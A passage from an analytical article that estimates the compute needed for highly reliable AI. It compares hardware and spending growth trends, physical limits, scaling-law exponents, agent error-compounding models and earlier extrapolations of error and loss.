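Extra spending helps less with training. Training a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters costs about $300 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Spending $100 billion would buy about 330 times as much compute, but that would shorten the wait by less than 13 years. The seventy-year estimate is therefore too short for training, even though it underestimates how much developers would spend on memory.

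### Other growth rates

The price-performance of AI hardware has generally improved more slowly than a doubling every 18 months. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate at which an improvement of 14 orders of magnitude would take 123 years.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is that computing performance per dollar grew 49% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, so chips that sold well counted for more. It adjusted for inflation and multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so that a switch to lower precision would not look like progress. At 49% a year, a gain of 14 orders of magnitude would take 81 years.

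The trend rests on only 12 quarters, and improvement was uneven. Price-performance rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An improvement of 14 orders of magnitude would take about 550 years at the first rate and 47 at the second. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the whole series is 36% to 66% a year, which implies 64 to 105 years. A longer comparison supports the middle of that range. The GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. It is therefore 37 times more cost-effective, which over about nine years is again an improvement of roughly 49% a year.

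Measures of total computing power grow much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the capacity to run AI agents by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models.

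The table converts these rates into waiting times. The column for 14 orders of magnitude assumes, as Zhan and colleagues do, that model size grows as fast as hardware. The last column counts training compute.

| Trend | Growth per year | What drives it | Years for 14 orders of magnitude | Years for 28 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance (Rahman) | 1.30-fold | Technology | 123 | 246 |
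| Moore's law, doubling every two years | 1.41-fold | Technology | 93 | 186 |
| Price-performance since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49-fold | Technology | 81 | 162 |
| Moore's law, doubling every 18 months | 1.59-fold | Technology | 70 | 140 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | Technology and spending | 35 | 70 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3-fold | Technology and spending | 27 | 54 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Technology and spending | 21 | Does not apply |
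| Training compute of frontier models | 5-fold | Technology, spending and longer runs | 20 | 40 |

The choice of trend moves the date by about a century, far more than a moderate error in the slope of the Survival Game line would. But the trends in the last four rows can't continue for the periods in the table.

### Separating technology from spending

A company can double its computing power by waiting for better chips or by buying twice as many of the current ones. The faster trends in computing power reflect both better chips and larger purchases. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both rising 1.6-fold a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and in 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000.

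The same method works for chip sales. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it each year, spending has to grow by about 68% a year. The purchases that Epoch AI tracks grew by 63%, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, which is close to that rate.

Training compute depends even more on spending. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute by this figure leaves 1.43-fold growth from everything else, which is close to the annual improvement in price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, better technology therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for nearly all the rest.

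In one year, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects newer chips that run models better than their arithmetic speed alone would predict. Epoch AI built a separate index of inference performance (how well chips run trained models) for this reason, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The increase may greatly affect how many agents companies can deploy. It is a poor basis for estimating when hardware could support a model with 10^26 parameters, because it covers only one year and measures how well chips run models that are already trained.

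Fast trends can also change quickly. The computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. At that rate, growing by 14 orders of magnitude would have taken only 18 years. At the 2.5-fold rate since 2024, it would take twice as long. Bogaart and colleagues mention some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between generations of chips.

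### Limits of money, energy and chip physics

Spending can grow much faster than the economy only while it is a small part of the economy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that growth continued, Anthropic alone would be spending as much as today's world output in less than six years. Spending on all AI chips would reach that level in about 13 years at its 2025 growth rate.

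Financing could slow the growth long before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends in scale to continue through 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year, four more years would add nearly three of the 28 orders of magnitude that the projected model requires.

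Training compute has a further limit, because it has been growing about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This is possible while a few developers take a growing share of the world's computing power or devote more of their share to one run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. One run cannot use more than all of the world's computing power. If the largest run used 1% of the world's annual computing today and its share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

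A more realistic projection would have spending rise and then level off. If annual spending on AI chips grows a hundredfold from its 2025 level, to about $20 trillion, and then stays there, it provides two of the 14 orders of magnitude. Improvements in price-performance would have to provide the other 12, which would take 69 years at 49% a year. This almost exactly matches Zhan and colleagues' figure, but only by coincidence, because they assume no growth in spending and faster growth in technology. Under the same assumptions as the 69-year estimate, the 28 orders of magnitude in training compute would take 150 years.

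Energy rules out the fast trends as well. Epoch AI estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's consumption. Suppose AI uses 20 gigawatts now, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips grows 1.6-fold, as with the leading supercomputers. Over the 35 years in the table, the number of chips would grow about 15-million-fold. If each chip still used as much power as today, they would draw about 3 × 10^17 watts, more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

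That leaves better chips, but the size of atoms limits Moore's law in its original sense, the growth in the number of transistors per chip. Transistors on the most advanced chips are about 50 nanometres apart. Fitting 10^14 times as many into the same flat area would require a spacing ten million times smaller, about the width of an atomic nucleus. Manufacturers can stack transistors in layers, but each layer adds to the cost and produces heat that has to escape.

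Price-performance can improve without smaller transistors, but only until electricity becomes the main expense. An H100 and its share of a data center cost about $50,000 and draw 1.6 kilowatts. Over five years they use about 70,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $5,000 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the hardware were free but used the same amount of electricity, computing would be only about 11 times cheaper. So at today's electricity prices, around 13 of the 14 orders of magnitude would also require chips that use less energy per operation.

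Ordinary chips can't improve that much. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. An H100 in a data center uses about 1.6 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP. Even if each operation erased only one bit, energy efficiency could improve by a factor of at most about 5 × 10^8, which is less than nine orders of magnitude. A multiplication on a conventional chip erases many bits, so the possible improvement is smaller still.

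Hutter, who also assumed a doubling every 18 months, thought in 2012 that Moore's law could continue for many more decades before reaching the best computer that physics permits. That limit is indeed far away. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. The 70-year calendar therefore holds only if a different kind of computer replaces today's chips without interrupting the 18-month doubling. The alternative is to improve training methods so that fewer parameters are required.

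## Why reliability might need so much scale, and why it might not

Whether better training methods could reduce the number of parameters needed depends on why the projected number is so large. Zhan and colleagues attribute it to both the tasks and the systems. They argue that in many human tasks, a small change in the question changes the whole answer, a property they call criticality. Current systems memorize answers and search outward from them, which works badly when similar questions have very different answers.

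The examples come from several fields. Whether a material superconducts depends on whether its temperature is above or below a threshold. In law, a slight difference in a suspect's conduct can separate murder from manslaughter. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation x^n + y^n = z^n. Mathematicians proved it early for small values of n, but the general proof took more than two centuries longer.

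### The sandpile model

A physical system is in a critical state when a small disturbance can spread through all of it. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described systems that reach such a state without anyone tuning them, a behavior they called self-organized criticality. Their standard example is the sandpile model. In its simplest version, each cell of a flat grid can hold three grains of sand. A cell that receives a fourth grain topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbors. Any neighbor that already held three grains then topples too, and grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear. If someone keeps adding single grains, the grid fills until grains leave about as fast as they arrive. From then on most added grains have little effect, but a few cause avalanches across much of the grid. The probability of an avalanche falls with its size approximately as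 a power law.

Zhan and colleagues treat each cell as a concept and each link between cells as a dependence between concepts. Adding a grain represents changing a question slightly, and the size of the avalanche represents how far the right answer moves. They assume that an AI system starts from the remembered answer to a similar question and makes more wrong attempts the further the new answer is from it. Failure counts would then follow a power law because avalanche sizes do. A system that understood the rules could calculate the new answer directly, however large the avalanche.

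Zhan and colleagues tested the analogy by simulating sandpiles in two, three and four dimensions. Avalanche sizes roughly followed a power law each time, and the exponent rose with the number of dimensions. They compare this with the effect of scale. A larger model might have more paths from a remembered answer to a new one, just as a cell in a higher-dimensional grid has more neighbors.

Zhan and colleagues compared only the general shape of the two distributions. They did not alter real questions and measure how much the answers changed, and they did not match the sandpile's exponents to those of AI systems. The match would have been poor, because the exponent for avalanche sizes is between 1.2 and 1.3 in two dimensions and levels off at 1.5 from four dimensions upward, while the best of the image models that Zhan and colleagues also tested had decay rates of about 1.7. Taken literally,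 the analogy would also mean that no amount of scale could raise the decay rate to 3, which contradicts the projection of 10^26 parameters.

A critical task can require very little scale. A program of a few lines calculates every avalanche in the sandpile exactly. Criticality means that memorizing the answers takes a lot of storage, but it doesn't determine how large a system must be to learn the rule that produces them.

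### Other sources of a power law

Power laws are common in language. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) cites nine recognized scaling laws of natural text, some of which concern vocabulary. The best known is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r.

Zipf's law alone can produce a power law in a word-guessing test. A program that ignores the context and always guesses words in order of their overall frequency fails r − 1 times when the right word is the r-th most common. Under Zipf's law, the probability of x failures is then proportional to 1/(x + 1), which is close to a power law with exponent 1. This program doesn't search outward from remembered answers, and the result would be the same whether or not the task was critical. Zhan and colleagues tested a recommendation system that likewise ranks items by popularity,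 and its decay rate was below 1.

A mixture of easy and hard questions has a similar effect. Suppose that every guess at a question succeeds with the same probability q, independently of earlier guesses. The probability of x failures is then q(1 − q)^x, which falls exponentially, so the mean and variance are finite for any single question. Now suppose that q varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. Averaging over all questions gives

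P(x) = 1 / ((x + 1)(x + 2))

For large x this falls as 1/x², a decay rate of exactly 2. The rate is higher if very hard questions are rarer. In this account, a decay rate above 3 means that very few questions are nearly impossible for a system, and criticality is not involved.

The power law in the Survival Game is therefore weak evidence for criticality, since it would probably appear even without it. A much better test would be to change questions slightly and compare the shift in the right answer with the number of failures.

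### Small exponents and the price of reliability

A second argument for enormous scale starts from the scaling laws themselves. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with scientific simulations, where researchers routinely ask how much computing a more accurate result requires. Suppose that the error ε falls with compute C as

ε = k × C^(−a)

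where k and a are constants. To halve the error, compute must grow by a factor m for which m^(−a) = 1/2, so

m = 2^(1/a)

With a = 0.1, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute. With a = 0.05, it takes 2^20, or about a million times as much. Reducing the error tenfold takes 10^10 times the compute in the first case and 10^20 in the second. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, have an exponent of 1/2 and need 100 times the compute for a tenfold reduction, which scientists already consider slow.

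Coveney and Succi base their exponents on the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues, who measured loss. They acknowledge that loss differs from error, since driving loss towards zero can make a model worse. Critics objected that the exponents look small because the 2020 formula has no minimum loss above zero. The Chinchilla formula, which includes one, has an exponent of about 1/3 for parameters.

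Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that total loss still falls slowly when the floor of irreducible loss is included. If reducible loss makes up 20% of the total and falls with an exponent of 1/3, the total falls with an exponent of about 0.07. As models improve, the reducible share shrinks, and so does this effective exponent.

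Total loss is a poor measure of reliability, although the calculation is right. Much of the floor reflects a writer's free choice among suitable words, and failing to guess that choice is not really a mistake. Reducible loss is closer to what a better model could correct. If parameters and training text grow together, an exponent of 1/3 in parameters becomes about 1/6 in compute. Halving the reducible loss then takes 64 times the compute. Reducing it tenfold takes a million times the compute, which is still a large increase but 10,000 times smaller than the one needed for the tenfold reduction with a = 0.1.

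Succi and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason for small exponents. Suppose describing the data takes d independent coordinates, where d is called the intrinsic dimension. Dividing this d-dimensional space into small cubes with sides of length s takes N = s^(−d) cubes. If a model fits a straight line within each cube, its squared error is proportional to s^4, which equals N^(−4/d). They put the intrinsic dimension for modern chatbots at about 100, which gives an exponent of 0.04. The exponent is even smaller if the function being fitted is rough, meaning its output changes abruptly with its input.

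Roughness may be a more useful way to express what Zhan and colleagues mean by criticality, because it predicts slower gains from scale. But the derivation describes a model that covers the space with separate local approximations, which is close to memorizing. A model that learned a general rule could do better, as the short sandpile program does.

Reliability may also have limits that scale cannot overcome. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a theory in which every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size. Generating an answer one token at a time lowers that maximum, because errors compound at a rate that depends on how the tokens are correlated.

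### Small gains over many steps

Compounding can also make small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps. They assume that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the task. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. The length at which the success rate falls to s is

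n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that is 99% accurate on each step has even odds of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same odds of finishing a task of 693 steps. The improvement would raise an exam score by less than one percentage point, but it makes the length of task the system can finish ten times longer.

This is a strong reply to anyone who judges progress by exam scores, but it doesn't refute Coveney and Succi. When errors are rare, the longest chain of steps with an even chance of finishing without an error is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a chain ten times longer requires a tenfold lower error rate. The table shows the compute this would take under two possible exponents for the fall in error rate.

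| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success | Relative compute, a = 0.1 | Relative compute, a = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 10^20 | 10^12 |

The disagreement therefore depends on how fast errors per step fall in practice, and the exponents for loss seem to be a bad guide to that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organization METR, found that the task length at 50% success had doubled about every 207 days. In the simple chain model, this means errors per step halved in the same period. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases only about 2.5-fold in 207 days, far less than the 64-fold or 1,024-fold increase that the exponents imply is needed to halve errors. Better training methods, longer reasoning and better tools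 probably account for much of the difference.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how models handle long chains of steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failures had to be errors in carrying out the steps.

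The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, kept fewer than half of the running totals correct through 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't appear to diminish, although Sinha and colleagues tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

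Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect over 100 turns when the history was correct, so scale had largely solved the problem of long inputs, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

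Reasoning before answering did stop earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models trained to write out intermediate reasoning kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models perform more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while R1, a reasoning model with the same number of parameters, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.8% per step.

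The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Still, the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 weakens projections based on parameter count, since R1's chain was more than 25 times as long with no increase in parameters.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to METR's tasks, measuring their length by the time a skilled person needs. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

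S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

T50 is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it acts as a half-life. An agent with a T50 of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

The formula also gives the task length for any other success rate. The length at 80% success is about a third of T50, and at 99% it is 1/69. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord calculated that if task lengths double every seven months, 99% reliability at a given length arrives about four years after 50% reliability. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes two more years. These delays are much shorter than the decades in the Survival Game projection, but they assume the doubling continues.

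The constant-hazard model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable constant instead of two. It slightly overestimated the length of tasks that agents could complete with high reliability. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, agents' task lengths were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, whereas the model predicts about three times. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

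In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can take the form

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

With k = 1, the Weibull distribution is the half-life model, and with k below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task continues. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the agent with a T50 of one hour completes 35% of two-hour tasks, more than under the half-life model. But it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about three seconds, or about 1/1,160 of T50. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution and gives a task length at 99% reliability that is about 20 times greater. Ord concludes that task lengths at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

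A falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose the risk of failure per minute is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. The long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be low-risk ones, so the average risk appears to fall with length. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same curve could even come from tasks in which the risk rises. A mixture of easy and hard questions produces a power law in failure counts through the same effect.

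### Checking, retrying and independent errors

Checking steps and retrying the failures changes all of these calculations. Suppose that a step fails 1% of the time, a check catches 90% of the failures, and the system repeats the step until the result passes. If the errors are independent and the check never rejects a correct result, about 0.1% of steps still end in an error. The length of task that the system has even odds of finishing without an error grows from 69 steps to almost 690. Getting the same improvement through scale with a = 0.1 would take ten billion times the compute.

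Retrying an entire task can help as much. An agent that succeeds half the time has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. If a reliable test of the final result is available, seven attempts at a task of length T50 would replace the 69-fold increase in T50 that Ord's original model requires for 99% reliability.

But an agent may fail at the same task every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs, which found that in 83% of the sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, that would have happened in about 60% of sets. Retrying is therefore less useful than the calculation suggests. Asking the same model to check itself has a similar weakness. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers lengthened chains only slightly, and that prompting models to verify their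 answers didn't fully prevent errors from spreading.

The effect of correlated errors depends on where they occur. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, it completes a chain of 693 steps about once in a thousand attempts. If all the errors fall in 1% of the tasks, it completes the other 99% without a mistake but fails that 1% however many times it retries.

The assumption that a step is equally difficult in short and long tasks also fails. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chains of 24 or 48 simple arithmetic steps, with the first 24 steps identical. The model got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained much of the effect. Multiplying success rates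 from short tasks would therefore overestimate performance on long ones, unless the system divides the work so that each part has a short input.

The Survival Game assumes that a system recognizes the right answer as soon as it appears. In the language tests, however, the model ranks all its attempts before the first guess, so it can't use a wrong guess to improve the next one, as a programmer can with an error message. The decay rate may therefore underestimate systems that learn from feedback while they work.

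This kind of feedback is much easier to get for some tasks than for others. Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof line by line. Coding and mathematics already have much smaller projected sizes than general web text, where a word can only be checked against the one the original writer chose.

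## Compute requirements extrapolated from error rates and text-prediction loss

Forecasters were extrapolating error curves to distant targets several years before the Survival Game, and some of their results can now be compared with what developers later built. The early projections used error rates and scores on particular tests. A later one used text-prediction loss, which falls more smoothly, but using it requires an argument about what level of loss would matter.

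### Data and model sizes for target accuracies

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, calculated how much data and how large a model it would take to reach accuracies that experts in each field considered desirable. They relied on curves from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which error falls as a power law in the number of training examples. If the exponent is b, the required increase in data is

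(current error / target error)^(1/b)

For image classification b was 0.309, so cutting the error from 19.4% to 5% would take 81 times as much data. For models that predict the next word, b was only 0.066. Lowering their loss from 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word would take 100 times as much data, although that is an improvement of only a quarter. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

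Models would have to grow along with the data, though more slowly. The word model would need 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words. The most demanding case, a model that predicts text one character at a time, would need 146 billion parameters, 456 times as many as the best such model then had. On a single chip, one pass through the training data would take about 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. Hestness and colleagues showed that a design that needs less computation, run on 1,024 chips, could cut the word model's time to 6.2 days.

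Models of this size arrived almost immediately. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hestness and colleagues were less accurate about architecture. They expected language models to remain recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, and urged chip designers to support them. GPT-3 was a transformer, which can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

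The curve also included no minimum loss, although the word model's target was close to an estimate of the entropy of English, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The Chinchilla formula puts the lowest possible loss at about 1.7 nats per token, or 1.8 in a later refit. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is roughly 2.4 to 2.5 nats per word, about the same as the target. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, but a hundredfold increase in data would probably not have reached the target.

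### The price of lower ImageNet error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and compared systems' error rates with the compute they used. The longest record was for ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems identify objects in photographs.

They began with a theoretical minimum for the compute needed to reduce error. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. If parameters must grow in proportion to the data, the model must also be at least four times larger. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least 16-fold.

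Thompson and colleagues found a far steeper requirement when they estimated the compute that systems actually used from their hardware and training time. Halving the ImageNet error took about 2^14, or 16,000, times as much compute. The best system at the time had an error of 11.5%. Reaching 5% would take 100,000 times its compute and cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost about $10^20.

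These figures assume a power law. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well but put the compute for a 5% error rate at 10^36 FLOP instead of 10^28. For a 1% error rate, the exponential curve gave 10^129 FLOP and the power law gave 10^37. The existing results offered little basis for choosing between the two curves.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They meant the projections to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and warned that computing costs would soon hold it back. But developers went on to spend far more, mostly on language models. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times the compute of the 2020 ImageNet system.

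The price might not stay so high, because their regression also suggested that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would make up the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years, and cheaper hardware would shorten the wait. At the 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar used in Epoch AI's compute-based framework, 10^28 FLOP costs $25 billion.

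### Extending GPT-3's benchmark scores

OpenAI tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on a wide range of language tasks. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used the results to estimate when larger models would approach the best possible scores.

Finnveden plotted the scores against loss because plotting them against model size would have understated the gain from size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was barely enough for the largest model but far more than the small ones could use efficiently, and the extra text made the small ones unusually good for their size. Finnveden then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to find the compute that each loss would require. Two of those formulas contradicted each other beyond about 10^12 parameters, because one let the training data grow too slowly. Finnveden used the more demanding one.

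Most task categories improved at similar rates. Finnveden extended the trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves, which level off as scores approach their maximum. Near-best scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. Finnveden thought 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute was more likely to be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce that cost to $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years.

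Later results fit the S-shaped curves fairly well. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined models of 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute, and found a fairly smooth S-shaped relationship. GPT-4's average on the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison was close to the extrapolated trend. The conversion from loss to compute needed more revision, because reaching a given loss takes less compute under the Chinchilla formula than under the 2020 formulas.

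Finnveden expected a model with near-best benchmark scores to be able to automate customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most paid work. This was a personal judgment, because benchmark scores don't measure how much work a model can take over.

### Loss as evidence of who wrote a text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to derive the compute requirement from text-prediction loss. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) offered it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* as an alternative to brain-based projections such as Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors. Barnett had earlier treated a loss equal to the entropy of text as roughly human-level performance. In the Chinchilla formula, loss reaches that level only with infinite compute, so a usable loss threshold has to be slightly higher.

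To decide how far above, Barnett and Besiroglu imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge knows how probable each token would be in human writing, p(x), and in the model's writing, q(x). Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds in favour of a human author by

ln(p(x) / q(x))

If a person wrote the text, the average shift per token is

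KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The model's loss on human text is the entropy of the text plus KL. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of the entropy, so KL is the reducible loss:

KL = L − E = A / N^α + B / D^β

A judge who starts with even odds and wants odds of R to 1 needs evidence worth ln(R) in total. The number of tokens required is therefore about

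k = ln(R) / (L − E)

At 10-to-1 odds, ln(R) is 2.3 and the judge is 91% sure. Halving the reducible loss doubles k, the length of text the judge has to read. Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's k-performance.

The formula leaves out cases in which misleading evidence leads the judge to the wrong answer, and including them would shorten the average by 18% at these odds. It also uses the loss on human text, although a judge reading the model's own text gains evidence at a somewhat different rate. Because tokens in a text depend on one another, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the average evidence per token settles to a fixed value over a long text.

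Inferring ability from imitation assumes that a program whose output is hard to distinguish from an expert's is also competent. The paper uses chess as its example. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Very few games last that long, so the program is hard to identify within any one game. If it regularly made moves that a grandmaster would recognize as weak, it would be identified sooner. Its play should therefore be about as good as a grandmaster's, or better.

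For science, the comparable unit is a research paper. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that a model can do the research behind a paper if it can write whole papers that experts can't distinguish from real ones. They treat the compute needed to train such a model as an upper bound on the compute needed to automate science, because there may be easier ways to do that than copying scientists.

Real judges need more text than ideal ones. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by dividing the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor, which multiplies the required length by the same amount. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 10,000 tokens where an ideal judge needs 200.

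### A model with a trillion parameters

Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With the Chinchilla constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them, its reducible loss is

406.4 / (10^12)^0.34 + 410.7 / (2 × 10^13)^0.28 = 0.034 + 0.077 = 0.111

An ideal judge would need 2.3 / 0.111, or about 21 tokens, to reach 10-to-1 odds. That is roughly the length of a sentence.

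In 2024 Besiroglu and other researchers at Epoch AI fitted the formula again for *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. With their constants, the same model has a reducible loss of

482.01 / (10^12)^0.3478 + 2085.43 / (2 × 10^13)^0.3658 = 0.032 + 0.028 = 0.061

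The judge now needs about 38 tokens. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but the gap becomes very large for longer texts. The table gives the compute at which a judge would need 10,000 tokens, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter throughout.

| Constants | Tokens an ideal judge needs at 10^12 parameters | FLOP to reach 10,000 tokens, ideal judge | FLOP to reach 10,000 tokens, judge with a slowdown of 50 |
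|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 21 | 10^44.5 | 10^32.7 |
| Original, before rounding | 23 | 10^43.8 | 10^32.3 |
| 2024 refit | 38 | 10^39.7 | 10^30.1 |
| 2024 refit with five outliers included | 50 | 10^38.8 | 10^29.3 |

With an ideal judge, the refit lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 60,000. At fivefold annual growth in training compute, the requirement would be met about seven years sooner. If compute grew only through better price-performance, at 49% a year, it would be met about 28 years sooner.

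Part of the gap comes from fixing the ratio at 20. With the original constants, the best ratio at this scale has far more text per parameter, and using it lowers the requirement to 10^43.4 FLOP. The refit's figure barely changes at its own best ratio, so the two estimates still differ by almost four orders of magnitude.

### Why the same data gave different answers

Both sets of constants come from fitting the same formula to the same series of experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors of their fit over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that their fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. The averaging also made their confidence intervals implausibly narrow. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, such intervals would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had fewer than 500.

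Rounding added a further error, because the paper printed β as 0.28 when the original value was 0.2849. In the table, using the rounded constants raises the compute for 10,000 tokens more than fourfold.

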